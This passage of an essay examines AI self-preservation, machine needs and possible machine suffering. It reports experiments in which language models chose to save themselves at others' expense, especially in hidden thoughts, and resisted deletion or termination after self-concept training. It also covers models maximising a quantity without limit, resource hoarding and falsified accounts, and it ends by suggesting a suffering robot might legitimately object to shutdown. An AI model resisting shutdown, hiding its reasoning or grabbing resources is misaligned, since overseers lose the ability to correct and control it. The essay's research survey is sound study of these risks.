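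In a larger test, Lu and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between an ethical option and one that would save the model at others' expense. Each model had to write one thought for users and another to keep hidden. Grok-4 chose to save itself in 2.7 per cent of its public thoughts and 68.2 per cent of its hidden ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in less than 3 per cent of either. Asking a model for a hidden thought strongly encourages it to write a character with something to hide.

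*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on scheming AI for similar reasons. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, when researchers were impressed by anecdotes and some unknowingly prompted the apes to make the right signs. The paper calls for better control conditions and less talk of what models think or intend. It still treats the danger as serious, partly because models could copy schemes described in their training text.

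Clearer evidence comes from an experiment that changed what models said they were. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, it meant a particular file of weights, a single running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues included no preferences about survival.

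In hypothetical choices, the trained models defended whatever the dialogues had presented as the self. Those that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Those that identified with a running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. The trained models did not generally resist other changes more than the originals. The models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74 per cent of cases if an identical copy would take over, but in only 18 per cent if an unrelated system would.

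Reading a thousand sentences would not redirect an animal's will to live towards something new, so the result is evidence for imitation rather than an animal-like drive, although the models only chose between options in imaginary situations. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), which discusses other experiments of this kind, also denies that they demonstrate a survival drive comparable to an animal's, but it considers the tendency towards self-preservation genuine and measurable.

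A model that is only imitating a desperate manager can still falsify real accounts if it has access to real tools. Engineers can hope to remove this behaviour by describing the situation to the model differently, but they could no longer hope to do so if they gave it a real survival drive.

### Needs with a ceiling

Supporters of giving machines needs can reply that a need is safer than an ordinary goal because an agent can satisfy it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the well-known example of a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible, which never has enough. A machine designed instead to keep its battery at 80 per cent can stop charging once it reaches that level.

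Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö built safety benchmarks around this difference in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024). Their small simulated worlds test whether agents keep several needs within limits, avoid taking too much and leave resources for others. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on simple text versions of such tasks. The models often managed well at first but then began to maximise one quantity without limit, even though the task penalised excess.

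Limiting what an agent needs each day does not limit how much it might store for the future. Suppose a robot uses one battery a day, and the chance that a power cut outlasts *n* spare batteries is 1 in 2ⁿ. With ten spares, the risk of running out is about 1 in 1,000, and with twenty it is about 1 in a million. Each battery reduces the risk by less than the one before, but if the robot's only goal is to stay charged and collecting batteries has no downside, it never has a reason to stop.

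This is a problem for Christov-Moore and colleagues, who combine needs that an agent can satisfy with a drive to maximise empowerment, its influence over what happens next. No level of empowerment satisfies that drive, and an agent that always seeks more influence is close to what Omohundro warned about. A designer could cap the drive or limit how far ahead the agent looks, but the argument that such agents would generalise and care for others depends on their looking far ahead.

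### Machines that might suffer

Some writers who connect adaptive behaviour with having something to lose also think that vulnerability makes events matter to a being. If they are right, a truly vulnerable machine might be able to suffer. Christov-Moore and colleagues come close to saying this when they write of teaching a "what" to be a "who". They also treat negative feeling as based on the prediction that an agent is losing its ability to survive.

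In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He thinks a being can suffer if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, experiences bad states as its own, and cannot recognize them as mere representations. Nobody knows how to test a machine for all of this, and software is easy to copy, so a single mistake could produce suffering on an enormous scale. Agents with needs make the worry more concrete because they learn from repeated deprivation. Each training run in Yoshida and Man's row of squares lasted a million steps. Such a simple agent is very unlikely to have felt anything, but a more sophisticated one might need just as much training.

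The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on life, because brains evolved to regulate living bodies and their activity is inseparable from metabolism. On his view, simulated hunger may hurt nobody, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. This largely removes the worry that agents in simulators could suffer, but it makes some proposals for robust machines more troubling, especially those that involve living tissue or hardware that must maintain itself.

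Functionalists hold that a state is painful because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers has defended a version of this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing. Seth replies that a perfect replacement may be impossible, since neurons do much more than exchange signals. If functionalists are right, simulating an agent's body instead of building one would not prevent the agent from suffering.

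Most functionalists think suffering requires much more than a variable and a set point, so functionalism does not imply that every machine with a need can suffer. Neither they nor Seth would normally worry about a robot with a battery gauge and a rule for when to charge. Enactivists who say that such a robot only appears to have needs can also dismiss the worry. But if they want to build robots with real needs because those would be more robust, they cannot use the same argument for those robots.

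Suffering would also complicate the safety problem. Today people can switch off a faulty robot, change its goals or delete it without wronging it. If the robot had a life that mattered to it, each of these precautions might harm it, and it would have a legitimate reason to object.
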